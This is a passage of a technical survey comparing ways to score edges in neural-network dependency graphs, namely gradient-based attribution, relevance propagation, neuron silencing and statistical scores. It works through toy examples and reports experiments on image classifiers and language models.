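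Another variant moves the source neuron's own activation instead of the input. If only one source moves while the others stay at their actual values, its score equals the effect of silencing it, by an identity that Ancona and colleagues give. Both sources of *t* then score 0 and both sources of *u* score 1. Arora and colleagues write their integrated-gradient formula for edges this way, although they used IG-inputs when they compared edges. A method called "integrated gradients" is therefore not always complete, because completeness requires all the sources to move together.

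Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for moving a whole layer in a straight line. The researchers wanted to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. They accepted the four axioms above and added a fifth, about changes of coordinates. A layer's axes can be rotated so that one of them points along the activation vector for a given input, which makes all the other coordinates zero on that input. The fifth axiom therefore requires that the axis along the vector receive the whole score and the others nothing. Only the straight line guarantees this for every target, because any other path makes some of the other coordinates non-zero along the way, and for some targets they would then receive a score.

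The researchers justify the fifth axiom by arguing that hidden layers have no obvious natural axes. This is a good reason when the sources are directions in the residual stream, but a weaker one when they are neurons, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately and so singles out a set of axes. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why feedforward activations give much smaller circuits than feedforward outputs do. Without the fifth axiom, the argument supports path methods in general.

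Apollo Research also describes a problem with adding up scores across several layers. A target with a sigmoid activation function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) has an activation of 0.5 when its sources are at a reference of zero. The sources' scores then add up to the target's activation minus 0.5, but when the target is itself a source for the next layer, its reference is 0. Using averages as references doesn't solve the problem, because a layer's average activation is usually not what it would compute from the average of the layer below. The researchers combine each source's scores across inputs by taking their root mean square, which gives up completeness.

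One commenter rejected completeness, the requirement that scores add up to a fixed total, and saw no reason to care about the gradient near the reference. The reply was that scores without a fixed total hardly seem to be attributions. The disagreement is partly about what the scores are for. A score of 1/2 doesn't help someone who wants to know the effect of silencing one neuron if that effect is 1, but adding up edges, or comparing a source's share of one target with its share of another, requires a fixed total.

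### NeurFlow's graphs for image classes

To draw the graph for a class, Cao and colleagues take images that the network assigns to the class and cut them into patches of various sizes, since small patches can show simple features and large ones more complex features. For each target neuron, NeurFlow then does the following:

1. It finds the 50 patches that activate the target most.
2. It scores every source in the layer below by integrated gradients with a reference of zero, adding up the scores over all positions in the feature map and all 50 patches.
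3. It keeps the 16 sources with the largest absolute scores.
4. It clusters the 50 patches, treating two patches as similar if they produce similar average activations in the feature maps of the layer below.
5. It recomputes the scores for each cluster of patches and divides each one by the sum of the absolute scores of the 16 sources. The results are the edge weights.

Clustering the patches accounts for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A source can have a separate edge to the target for each cluster, so the graph can show that the source matters for one kind of patch but not another.

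Cao and colleagues want to find the set of at most 16 sources whose removal would most change which patches excite the target. Testing every possible set is infeasible, so they use the scores to choose one. For each target, they compared the chosen set with 100 random sets of the same size. Removing the chosen set nearly always changed the target's top patches more.

Finally, NeurFlow groups the neurons within a layer. It puts two neurons in the same group if some of the patches that excite them fall into the same cluster, and the edge between two groups is the sum of the edges between their neurons. In ResNet50, the graph for the class "bee" contained groups for pink petals and green backgrounds as well as for bees. Most pictures that the network misclassified as bees had high scores for the petals and the background. When Cao and colleagues silenced those groups, the network no longer classified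 the pictures as bees. Silencing random neurons made almost no difference.

The edge weights are no longer complete in the original sense, because their absolute values add up to 1 over the 16 sources that NeurFlow keeps, whether those sources account for nearly all of the target's activation or only a small part of it. Readers can use the weights to compare the sources of one target, but not to determine how much the graph leaves out.

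### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, dates from 2015 and doesn't involve a path. The target starts with a relevance equal to its own activation. Relevance then moves down the network one layer at a time. A neuron j with relevance Rⱼ passes on to source i

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · wᵢⱼxᵢ / Σₖ wₖⱼxₖ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j. Each source adds up what it receives from all the neurons above it. Since the fractions for each neuron sum to 1, every layer has the same total relevance as the one above. This property, called conservation, is a layer-by-layer form of completeness.

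The denominator can be close to zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, if the sources of a sigmoid target contribute 5 and −4.99, the pre-activation is 0.01 and the activation is about 0.50, so the scores are about 251 and −251. To prevent this, the epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as the denominator. Adding 0.1 in this example shrinks the scores to about 23 and −23. They are still large, and they add up to 0.05 instead of 0.50, so the epsilon rule weakens completeness. The gamma rule instead increases the positive weights, which makes cancellation less likely but favours sources that raise the target.

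Ancona and colleagues proved that relevance propagation with the epsilon rule amounts to gradient times activation with a modified gradient. Where backpropagation multiplies by the slope of the activation function, f′(z), relevance propagation multiplies by the ratio f(z)/z. For ReLU, both are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, so the two methods give the same scores in a network with only ReLU neurons. Relevance propagation with this rule can improve on gradient times activation only with other activation functions. For the clipping function in *t*, the slope at 3 is 0 but the ratio is 1/3, so *a* scores 2/3 and *b* scores 1/3, as with integrated gradients.

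The result for *u* depends on whether the denominator includes the bias of −1. In the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, it does, so the denominator is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, each source scores 1, and the bias scores −1. If the denominator includes only the sources, it is 2, and each source scores 1/2.

| Score on the input *a* = *b* = 1 | *t*: *a*, *b* | *u*: *a*, *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
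| Integrated gradients | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Propagation, bias takes a share | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 1 |
| Propagation, bias takes no share | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Both treatments of the bias are defensible. Giving the bias a share of −1 shows that it lowers *u*. But a dependency graph usually has no node for the bias, and without one the scores shown add up to twice the activation.

DeepLIFT, a related method, avoids the choice by comparing the actual run with a reference run. It replaces the slope with (f(z) − f(z′))/(z − z′), in which the bias cancels. For a target directly above its sources, this is the formula for integrated gradients given earlier, but the two methods can give different results over several layers. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well, but not in networks that multiply activations together, where it also loses completeness.

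Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. For LRP, suppose the network first computes *p* = *a* − 1 in a neuron with no activation function, and then computes the target *u* = max(0, *p* + *b*). This is the same function of *a* and *b* as before. But on the input *a* = *b* = 1, *p* is 0, so LRP assigns no relevance to *p* and therefore none to *a*. If the bias gets no share, *b* scores 1 and *a* scores 0. Integrated gradients still give each 1/2.

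This objection is serious if the purpose is to explain what a network computes from its inputs. It is weaker for a dependency graph, which is supposed to show how the network carries out the computation. Still, few readers of such a graph would want *a* to disappear from it because of where the network subtracts 1.

### RelP and edges between language model neurons

Relevance propagation was developed largely on image classifiers. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to attribution patching in language models. RelP keeps the change in activation between the two prompts but replaces the gradient with the coefficient from relevance propagation. It needs no more passes than standard attribution patching and predicts the results of activation patching more accurately, especially for feedforward outputs and the residual stream.

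RelP computes the coefficient with an ordinary backward pass that treats some quantities as constants. It freezes the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation, as Anthropic's graphs do. It also linearises the activation functions in the feedforward blocks, which Anthropic's method does not need to do. For example, Llama's activation function, SiLU, is f(z) = z·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid. Freezing σ(z) leaves a linear function with slope σ(z), which equals f(z)/z, the ratio that Ancona and colleagues derived.

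Llama's neurons need one more rule, because gradient times activation counts the product of their two weighted sums twice. For 3 × 4 = 12, the gradient is 4 with respect to the 3 and 3 with respect to the 4, so each factor scores 12 and the total is 24. The half rule divides the gradient by two, so each factor scores 6. Arora and colleagues prove that this restores completeness for the feedforward blocks. Without the rule, relevance would double each time a route passed through a feedforward block.

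The proof applies to scores measured against a reference of zero. The linearised copy matches the real model only on the original prompt, so if the reference activations come from a second prompt, the scores may not add up to the difference between the two outputs. The method also requires someone to choose suitable rules for each architecture, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. The improvement over attribution patching was smaller for attention outputs.

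For edges between neurons, Arora and colleagues multiply the source's activation by the target's gradient in the linearised copy, again blocking the indirect routes. One can work out what this means for a Llama neuron. Let G and H be its two weighted sums, so that its activation is σ(G)·G·H, and let gₛ and hₛ be the amounts that source s contributes to them. With σ(G) frozen and the half rule applied, the score is

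½ · σ(G) · (gₛH + Ghₛ) = activation × ½(gₛ/G + hₛ/H)

A source's share of the target is therefore the average of its shares in the two sums. The shares of all the sources, including the token embeddings, add up to 1. The edges in a published graph add up to less than 1 because the graph shows only the neurons that passed the selection rule.

Arora and colleagues tried the method on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state.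 These experiments confirm that the neurons have the roles the graph suggests, but they do not test the weights of individual edges.

*ADAG* automates the grouping. For each neuron, it computes how much of the activation comes from each prompt token and how much the neuron contributes to each of the model's likely next tokens. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and language models write and test a description of each group. On the Dallas question, changing the activations of a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, with a probability of 93%.

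Because a complete score must assign the whole activation, it can give the largest share to a source that explains very little. In the same computation, most of a neuron's activation in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct traced back to the marker at the beginning of the text, which is the same for every prompt. This probably happens because attention heads often attend to the marker when no other token is relevant. ADAG leaves the marker out of its profiles. Even without the marker, the eight tokens before a neuron's position accounted well for its activation only in the first three layers.

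### Joint and conditional relevance

Propagation also makes it possible to score combinations of neurons in different layers. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, start from walks. A walk is a route through the network with one neuron in each layer, and the relevance of all walks together is 1. When relevance passes from a neuron n to the layer below, the share of source s is

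R(s | n) = Tₛₙ / Σₖ Tₖₙ

where Tₛₙ is the source's activation times its weight, possibly with the positive weights increased as in the gamma rule. The bias takes no share. The relevance of a walk is the product of the shares along it, times the relevance of the output neuron where it ends.

The rest of the framework works like probability theory, except that relevance can be negative. The joint relevance of several neurons is the sum over all walks that pass through all of them. The conditional relevance of s given n is their joint relevance divided by the relevance of n.

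Suppose that *t* and *u* are in the same layer and have relevances of 3/4 and 1/4 for some output. The conditional relevance of *a* is 2/3 given *t* and 1/2 given *u*. The joint relevance of *a* and *t* is then 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so half of the output's relevance passes through the edge from *a* to *t*. Another 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 passes through the edge from *a* to *u*, so the total relevance of *a* is 5/8. The share of this total that comes through *t* is (1/2)/(5/8) = 4/5.

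In a dependency graph, each edge is scored by the conditional relevance of the source given the target, which is the same whichever output one starts from. The joint relevance measures how much the edge matters for a particular output, so it changes with the output. The rescaled edges of Arora and colleagues are the same kind of quantity as the joint relevance. If the source and target are several layers apart, the conditional relevance sums over all the routes between them, so it corresponds to a total effect.

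An efficient algorithm avoids listing the walks. It sends relevance backward once and, in each layer with selected neurons, passes on only their relevance. But the framework requires the contributions to every neuron to have a positive sum. A neuron violates this condition if its sources all contribute negatively and it is active only because of a large positive bias. Connections that skip layers also require extra copies of neurons in the skipped layers.

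Xiong and colleagues tested joint relevance by removing two sets of neurons in different layers, first separately and then together, and measuring the effect on the output. They subtracted the effect of removing both sets from the sum of the separate effects, which gives zero if the sets contribute independently. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, joint relevance correlated with this quantity at 0.95, compared with 0.46 for the sum of the sets' separate relevances. For channels in VGG16, a larger image classifier, the correlations were 0.53 and almost zero. For clusters of channels, the gap was much smaller, 0.40 against 0.33. The separate relevances were at a disadvantage because they measure the importance of each set and not the overlap between them.

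Joint relevance is less suitable for measuring how much of an output a circuit accounts for. Adding a neuron from another layer leaves fewer walks that pass through the entire selection, so the joint relevance usually falls as the circuit grows. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose dividing the relevance of each walk equally among its neurons. The relevance of a circuit is then the sum of its neurons' shares, and all the neurons in the network together have a relevance of 1. They have tested this version only in a preliminary comparison.

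## Sensitivity scores, which silence a neuron and measure the change

To find out directly what would happen to the target without one of its sources, we can silence that source and measure how much the target changes. Scores that divide up an activation do not measure this change. Kwon and colleagues use it as a relevance score and call it neuron sensitivity.

Other researchers use "sensitivity" for quite different things:

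- A squared gradient. In the sensitivity analysis that Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) describe in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, the score of an input is the squared gradient of the output. For a car detector, this shows what would make a picture more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car in the first place.
- An axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues require that if an input differs from the reference in only one feature and the output differs too, that feature gets a non-zero score. They call this Sensitivity(a), and Sensitivity(b) is their name for the dummy axiom.
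- A measure of robustness. In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019), it is the change in a neuron's activation when someone alters the input slightly to fool the network. In *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020), it is the smallest change to a neuron's output that causes a misclassification, so a higher number means a less sensitive neuron.

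Here, a sensitivity score is the change in a target's activation after silencing a source.

### Measuring an effect instead of predicting it

Let T(x) be the target's activation and x′ the same source activations with source s at its reference value. The score of s is

T(x) − T(x′)

It is positive if the source was raising the target and negative if the source was holding it down.

A sensitivity score directly measures an effect that gradient scores only approximate. It doesn't require a linearised copy of the network or a separate rule for each type of layer. It also needs no derivative, so it works for neurons that output 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, even though their gradient is zero almost everywhere. However, the score is exact only for the intervention performed, including the reference value that replaces the neuron's activation.

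In the running example with *a* = *b* = 1, silencing either *a* or *b* changes *t* by 0 and *u* by 1, and silencing *c* changes neither target. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, silencing *a* gives the correct score of 1 for *t*, whereas the gradient misses *a*'s effect on *t*.

Both zeros for *t* are accurate, but they do not show that *t* needs at least one of the two sources. Averaging over inputs does not make the scores easier to interpret, because a target that needs only one source can have the same averages as a target that needs both. Over the four equally likely inputs, the scores of *a* and *b* each average 1/4 for both *t* and *u*.

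The main drawback is the number of reruns, and Ancona and colleagues note that such methods can take hours for a single image. But the comparison with gradients depends on how many targets one wants to explain. A backward pass scores the sources for only one target, while a rerun with one source silenced scores that source for every later neuron. To score all pairs between a layer of m sources and a layer of n targets on one input, silencing takes m reruns and gradients take n backward passes.

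Silencing every unit in a layer is now feasible on modest hardware. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes an experiment that silenced each of 4,065 learned features in one layer of a model of gene activity, using 20 cells per feature, and measured the effects in three later layers. The experiment took 17.7 hours on one Apple M2 Max chip. It would have taken about 20 days without storing the activations of the unmodified runs for reuse.

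### The edge score in Granular Concept Circuits

Kwon and colleagues apply silencing to neighbouring layers of image networks. Let a be the activations of a layer for one picture, â the same activations with source neuron c set to zero, and fᵢ the computation that leads to neuron i in the next layer. They first compute

S̃ᵢ = max(0, fᵢ(a) − fᵢ(â))

and then divide by the sum of these values:

Sᵢ = S̃ᵢ / Σⱼ S̃ⱼ

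Since the method silences one source at a time, the sum presumably runs over the neurons of the next layer. The score is then target i's share of all the drops that the source causes. It can rank the targets of one source, but not the sources of one target. Suppose silencing A lowers the target by 4 and the next layer's total by 40, while silencing B lowers the target by 1 and the total by 2. A scores 0.1 and B scores 0.5, although the target depends more on A. The drops before division are the right values for ranking a target's sources.

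The scores also depend on what counts as a layer. In ResNet50, a layer is a residual block, which runs several convolutions and adds the result to the block's input. Most blocks within a stage therefore pass a copy of each neuron's activation to the neuron with the same number in the next block. This probably explains why the published circuits often follow one number through several blocks, such as channel 618 through the last three. These edges may reflect copying more than new computation.

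#### Choosing which drops count

When one source is silent, most neurons in the next layer barely change and a few change a lot. Kwon and colleagues set the cutoff with the peak-over-threshold method from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, large values. The method takes the scores above a high percentile v and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts y by which they exceed it:

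P(S > v + y | S > v) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is the scale of the excesses, and ξ determines how slowly the tail thins out. The fitted curve indicates how large a score must be to count as exceptional. One still has to choose the percentile, and the paper recommends a value between 90 and 95. Lower percentiles add neurons to the circuits, but in the paper's tests this did not noticeably increase the effect of silencing the circuits. Because the cutoff is relative to the other scores, a source whose effects are all weak can still receive edges.

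Some of the neurons that drop sharply have no obvious connection with the source. A second score, the Semantic Flow Score, removes these links. It compares the images that activate the source most with those that activate the target most:

S_SF = |source's top images ∩ target's top images| / |source's top images|

If 10 of a source's top 50 images are also among the target's top 50, the score is 0.2. An edge must have a score above the average for the target's layer.

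This filter makes the graph easier to interpret, but it can remove real dependencies, because silencing a neuron can lower a target's activation even when the two respond to different images. For example, a car neuron may depend on a wheel neuron whose top images are mostly bicycles. The filter is also more likely to keep targets that respond to the same thing as the source than targets that combine several sources into something new. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a strict cutoff could remove valid connections, particularly in networks whose neurons respond to several unrelated things.

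#### Searching upward from root neurons

The search starts from root neurons, whose activations for the chosen picture are in the top 1% of their activations across the dataset. It silences a root, connects it to the neurons in the next layer that pass both cutoffs, and then silences each of those in turn. It stops when no more neurons pass. Each root gives one circuit, so a single picture can have many. A top 10% threshold finds more circuits, but some are less related to the picture.

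Kwon and colleagues silence neurons only one at a time because testing every combination of N neurons would take about 2ᴺ reruns. This method misses redundancy, as the zeros for *t* show. Also, because the search runs upward, the graph includes a target's sources only if the search happens to reach them. Finding all of a target's sources requires silencing each neuron in the layer below.

### Silencing whole circuits, and testing edges

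To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues silenced all their neurons at once and measured the logit, the network's score for a class before it turns the scores into probabilities. For comparison, they silenced the same number of random neurons, and the same number from outside the circuits. The averages over 100 ImageNet pictures were:

| Neurons silenced | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | VGG19 | MobileNetV3 |
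|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Circuit | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Outside the circuit | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

For three image transformers, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy instead, because layer normalisation can hide changes in the logits. Removing the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.6% to 39.7%, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 72.8%.

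The circuits clearly contain neurons that matter for the classification. But random neurons are a weak comparison, because the search starts from neurons that are unusually active on the picture. Silencing an active neuron changes more than silencing one already near zero. A comparison with equally active neurons would show how much the edge scores add. Rajaram and colleagues included the most active neurons as a comparison when they tested their gradient-based circuits.

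The results in the table are not evidence for individual edges, because silencing a neuron removes all its outgoing connections, including those not in the graph. Two graphs with the same neurons and entirely different edges would get the same result. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that circuits of neurons show which components matter but not how information flows between them.

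Kwon and colleagues tested edges in the last block of ResNet50. Removing them in order of their sensitivity scores steadily reduced the network's performance, and adding them in the same order improved it. These results support the ranking, but only in that block and for the final classification. A gradient method did slightly better on the same test. Kwon and colleagues also asked 33 people to judge the circuits, and more than 90% found the connections appropriate. This is weaker evidence, because the Semantic Flow Score had already removed the connections that would look odd to a person.

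Żukowska and colleagues intervene on edges directly. They run an image transformer on a picture and on a copy in which another model has painted over the object. To remove an edge, they replace the sender's term in the residual stream with its value from the painted-over picture, but only for that edge's receiver. They remove edges one after another, and leave an edge out if removing it hardly changes the score for the correct class. Their edges connect attention heads and feedforward blocks, but the same intervention works for neurons.

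For two neurons in a transformer, it needs no rerun at all if one only wants the effect on the target. In the earlier notation, source s contributes cₛ⟨w, uₛ⟩/Z to the target's pre-activation z. If the divisor Z stays fixed and the reference value is zero, the direct effect of silencing s is

f(z) − f(z − cₛ⟨w, uₛ⟩/Z)

Kramár and colleagues' repaired gradient score for edges uses the same calculation, so measuring the effect of direct edges of this kind takes hardly any more computation than approximating it. Measuring an effect that passes through other neurons requires reruns.

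Even a well-tested edge may depend on the choice of images. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out that replacing a few example images with equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially. They therefore run the search on many random subsets of the images and keep only the neurons or edges selected in a large enough share of the runs. They prove that, with high confidence, these selections stay the same when a limited number of images are added, removed or replaced. On unfamiliar kinds of images, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons.

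### Inhibition, which clipping removes

Kwon and colleagues set negative scores to zero because they want only positive relationships between neurons. A negative score means the target's activation rises when the source is silenced, so the source was inhibiting it. The resulting graph therefore shows which neurons activate a target but leaves out those that inhibit it.

A third target, *v* = max(0, *b* − *a*), illustrates the problem. When *a* = *b* = 1, *v* is 0. Silencing *a* raises *v* to 1, so *a* scores −1, which clipping changes to 0. Silencing *b* has no effect, so the clipped graph shows no sources for *v*, even though *v* is 0 only because *a* is active.

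Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) report in *What is Missing?* that inhibition is common in image classifiers. For each neuron in a late layer, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. Patches selected for activating the neuron least reduced the average activation from 2.98 to 0.94 in VGG19 and from 0.18 to 0.03 in ResNet50, while random patches reduced it only to 2.68 and 0.16. In several examples, features of one dog breed inhibited a neuron important for recognising a similar breed. Because the experiment altered the picture rather than individual source neurons, it establishes that inhibition occurs but doesn't identify which connections between neurons are responsible.

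Keeping the negative scores would not be enough to find these edges, because whatever inhibits a neuron is usually absent from the pictures that activate it most. The target *v*, for example, is active only when *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and silencing *a* then changes nothing because *a* is already zero. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute scores on pictures from other classes, where the inhibiting features appear. To find what inhibits a neuron, they look for inputs that minimise its pre-activation. The activation after ReLU is less informative because it is 0 both for a strongly inhibited neuron and for one that has nothing to respond to.

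Signed silencing scores give some idea of how many edges clipping might remove. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) silenced learned features in two models of gene activity and kept the effects that were large and consistent across cells. The target fell in 65% to 89% of these effects. Kendiukhov calls them "inhibitory" because the change is negative, but a target that falls when its source is silenced was getting support from it, so these edges are excitatory in the usual sense. The inhibitory edges are the other 11% to 35%, in which the target rose. The proportion could be different for neurons.

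### Effects that pass through several layers

Silencing a source and rerunning everything above it measures the source's total effect, including any effect that passes through intermediate layers. This matters little for neighbouring layers, but it can produce misleading edges between layers that are further apart.

One of Kendiukhov's examples has a feature for DNA damage in the first layer, another in the sixth, and a feature for a stage of cell division in the last. Silencing the first feature lowers both the second and the third, and silencing the second lowers the third. Kendiukhov interprets the first feature's effect on the third as a connection that bypasses the second. But the same result would appear if the whole effect passed through the second. Telling these apart would require silencing the first feature while holding the second at its original activation. If the third still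 fell, at least some of the effect would bypass the second.

### Sensitivity between concepts

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) also drew graphs with "sensitivity scores" in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, but they computed the scores from derivatives, without silencing anything. Each node is a group of similar image regions instead of a neuron. For each layer, the method cuts pictures of one class into regions and clusters them by the activations they produce. The centre of each cluster represents a concept, such as wheels or asphalt.

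To score an edge, the method trains a linear classifier to separate the earlier concept's regions from random images, using the activations of the earlier layer. The vector V perpendicular to the classifier's boundary points towards the concept. Let q be the centre of the later concept and h(x) the later layer's activations for region x. The sensitivity is

S(x) = −∇‖h(x) − q‖ · V

where the gradient is with respect to the earlier layer's activations. It is positive if a small step towards the earlier concept brings the later activations closer to q. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but this interpretation requires it.) The weight of the edge is the share of the later concept's regions for which S is positive.

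Like other gradients, these scores describe only the effect of a small change to the actual activations. The edge weight also doesn't reflect the size of the effect. An earlier concept that moves every region very slightly towards the later concept gets a weight of 1, while one with a large effect on 60% of the regions gets only 0.6.

Kowal and colleagues checked the weights by averaging them along the paths from each concept to the class output. The network tended to score a concept's regions higher for that class when the concept had stronger paths. They also traced how ResNet50 misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw. The network had encoded the wheels and handlebars as parts of a tricycle, but the folding hood and the background as parts of a rickshaw. Computing a graph took about 15 minutes for four layers and 36 hours for all layers.

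Kwon and colleagues object that such graphs make it hard to tell which parts of the network represent a concept, because a cluster centre is not a component of the network. However, a cluster centre can represent a concept spread over many neurons, which silencing neurons one at a time could miss.

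## Statistical scores, which use how activations vary across inputs

The circuits that Li and Subramani extracted for individual examples of a task had few neurons in common, so a dependency graph meant to describe the network in general needs evidence from many inputs. Statistical scores get this evidence by running the network on a large dataset and measuring how the activations of the source and the target vary.

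The main advantage of statistical scores is that one forward pass per input records the activations needed to score every source-target pair, without backward passes or reruns. They also use only activations that the network really produces, whereas silencing a neuron can put the network into a state that no input would cause. However, two neurons can vary together without any connection between them.

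### Correlation and mutual information

The simplest statistical score is the correlation between the source's activation x and the target's activation T:

r = Cov(x, T) / (σₓσ_T)

The covariance Cov(x, T) is the average product of the two neurons' deviations from their own averages, and σ is the standard deviation. The correlation is 1 or −1 for an exact linear relationship and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

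Mutual information also covers relationships that are not linear. It measures how much the source reduces the uncertainty about the target:

I(x; T) = H(T) − H(T | x)

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a constant has an entropy of 0.

In the running example, the covariance of *a* and *t* over the four inputs is 0.125, and their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.433, so the correlation is 0.577. Since *t* is 1 on three of the four inputs, its entropy is 0.811 bits. Knowing that *a* = 1 leaves no uncertainty about *t*, while knowing that *a* = 0 leaves 1 bit, because *t* is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the mutual information between *a* and *t* is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

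Source *b* has the same scores, and so does *c*, which has a weight of zero but always equals *a*. All three sources also have these scores for *u*. Both measures therefore connect the target to *c*, which has no influence on it, and neither distinguishes *t*, for which one source is enough, from *u*, which needs both *a* and *b*.

Statisticians have long known the first of these problems. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) describes how tests of one variable at a time select unimportant variables that correlate with important ones. Such tests can also miss important variables. Suppose a target is active when exactly one of two sources is active, and the sources are independent and each active half the time. The target is then active half the time whether or not a given source is active, so each source has a correlation and a mutual information of 0 with the target, although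 together they determine it completely. A single ReLU neuron cannot compute this function from a weighted sum of the sources, but a neuron two layers above them can.

One way to improve these scores is to use the network's weights, which are available here but have no counterpart in, say, a study of genes and disease. The other is to measure what a source adds to the information from all the other sources.

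### Weighting the variance

Knittel and Pfister combine the weights with the activation statistics. Their score follows from the formula for a transformer neuron's pre-activation, z = (Σ cₛ⟨w, uₛ⟩)/Z + β. If ĉₛ = cₛ/Z is the source's activation after normalisation, source s contributes ĉₛ⟨w, uₛ⟩ to the sum. A contribution that is the same on every input only shifts z by a constant, so it can't explain why the target responds to some inputs and not to others. The score is therefore the variance of the contribution:

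R = Var(ĉₛ⟨w, uₛ⟩) = ⟨w, uₛ⟩² · Var(ĉₛ)

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is constant across inputs and its square factors out of the variance. This squared weight alignment is specific to the pair of neurons, while the remaining variance is the same for all targets in a layer. Scoring a pair therefore takes one dot product, which is squared and multiplied by a variance that is already available.

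For *t*, the weights are 2, 1 and 0, and each source has a variance of 0.25, so *a*, *b* and *c* score 1, 0.25 and 0. For *u*, they score 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The unconnected source now scores zero for both targets.

If the sources are uncorrelated, their scores add up to the variance of the pre-activation, so each score is a share of that variance. For *t*, the total is 1.25, of which *a* accounts for 80%. If we keep some sources and replace the others with their averages, the squared correlation between the new pre-activation and the actual one equals the kept sources' share of the variance. Keeping the sources with the highest scores therefore gives the highest correlation for a given number of sources. Keeping only *a* gives a correlation of √0.8, or 0.89, while keeping only *b* gives √0.2, or 0.45.

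These scores can be misleading when sources are correlated. If *c* had a weight of −2, its contribution would cancel that of *a* on every input, and the pre-activation would equal *b*. Yet *a* and *c* would each score 1, and *b* only 0.25. Keeping only *a* would give a pre-activation uncorrelated with the actual one.

The score also uses the target's pre-activation, so it ignores the effect of clipping. After clipping, *t* depends on *a* and *b* in exactly the same way over the four inputs, but *a* scores four times as high as *b*. In a real network, a source could score high by varying the target's pre-activation on inputs where the target stays inactive.

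Squaring removes the sign, but one can recover it from the dot product. If the source's activation is positive, a negative dot product means the source inhibits the target. So the graph can include inhibitory edges, which Kwon and colleagues' silencing score removes.

### How few sources are enough

To test the score, Knittel and Pfister kept the highest-scoring sources of each target and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages c̄ₛ:

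z̃ = (Σ cₛ⟨w, uₛ⟩ over kept sources + Σ c̄ₛ⟨w, uₛ⟩ over the others) / Z + β

The sources include the individual dimensions of the attention outputs as well as neurons. The token and position embeddings always stay in.

They did this for every feedforward neuron in four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a more recent model with about 500 million. They computed the averages and variances on one part of MiniPile, a varied collection of texts, and ran the tests on another. They measured the correlation between z̃ and z across tokens, and how well z̃ separates the tokens on which the target is active (an activation above 0.5) from the rest. For the separation they used the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

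With 10% of the sources kept, both measures were high in all the models. With 5%, the AUROC was still above 0.9 in most layers. Random selection did much worse, with an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86 even when 25% of the sources were kept. The first layer needed hardly any sources, because its neurons depend mostly on the embeddings. In Qwen, the middle layers were harder to reproduce than the early and late ones.

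A neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has about 43,000 possible sources, including attention dimensions, and 5% of these is about 2,150, far too many edges for a readable graph. Fewer sources matter on any one input, because most neurons are inactive most of the time. When Knittel and Pfister also masked all but the most active 5% of each layer, the AUROC barely changed. If 10% of the sources are relevant to a target and 5% are active, only about 0.5% are both relevant and active.

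When 15% of the sources were kept, the layers just before the target usually supplied more than their share of them. In three of the five models, almost none of the kept sources came from the first attention layer.

Neither measure is sensitive to scale. If masking halved every pre-activation, the correlation and the AUROC would both be perfect, but the neuron would behave quite differently. Errors in one layer also can't affect the next, because each target gets its other inputs from the unmodified run.

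A second test avoids both weaknesses by applying all the masks in all layers at once and measuring perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Perplexity stayed close to the unmodified model's when a moderate share of sources was kept, but masking just 25% of the connections at random raised it noticeably.

Knittel and Pfister also compared their score with ranking sources by activation variance alone, which keeps the same sources for every target. As they kept fewer sources, perplexity began to rise more steeply and their score's advantage over the variance ranking shrank. This happened between 10% and 5% of sources kept for the two smaller GPT-2 models, at around 15% for the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% for Qwen. The test is harder on Qwen because each of its neurons multiplies two weighted sums, and the masks applied to both.

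#### Which factor does the work

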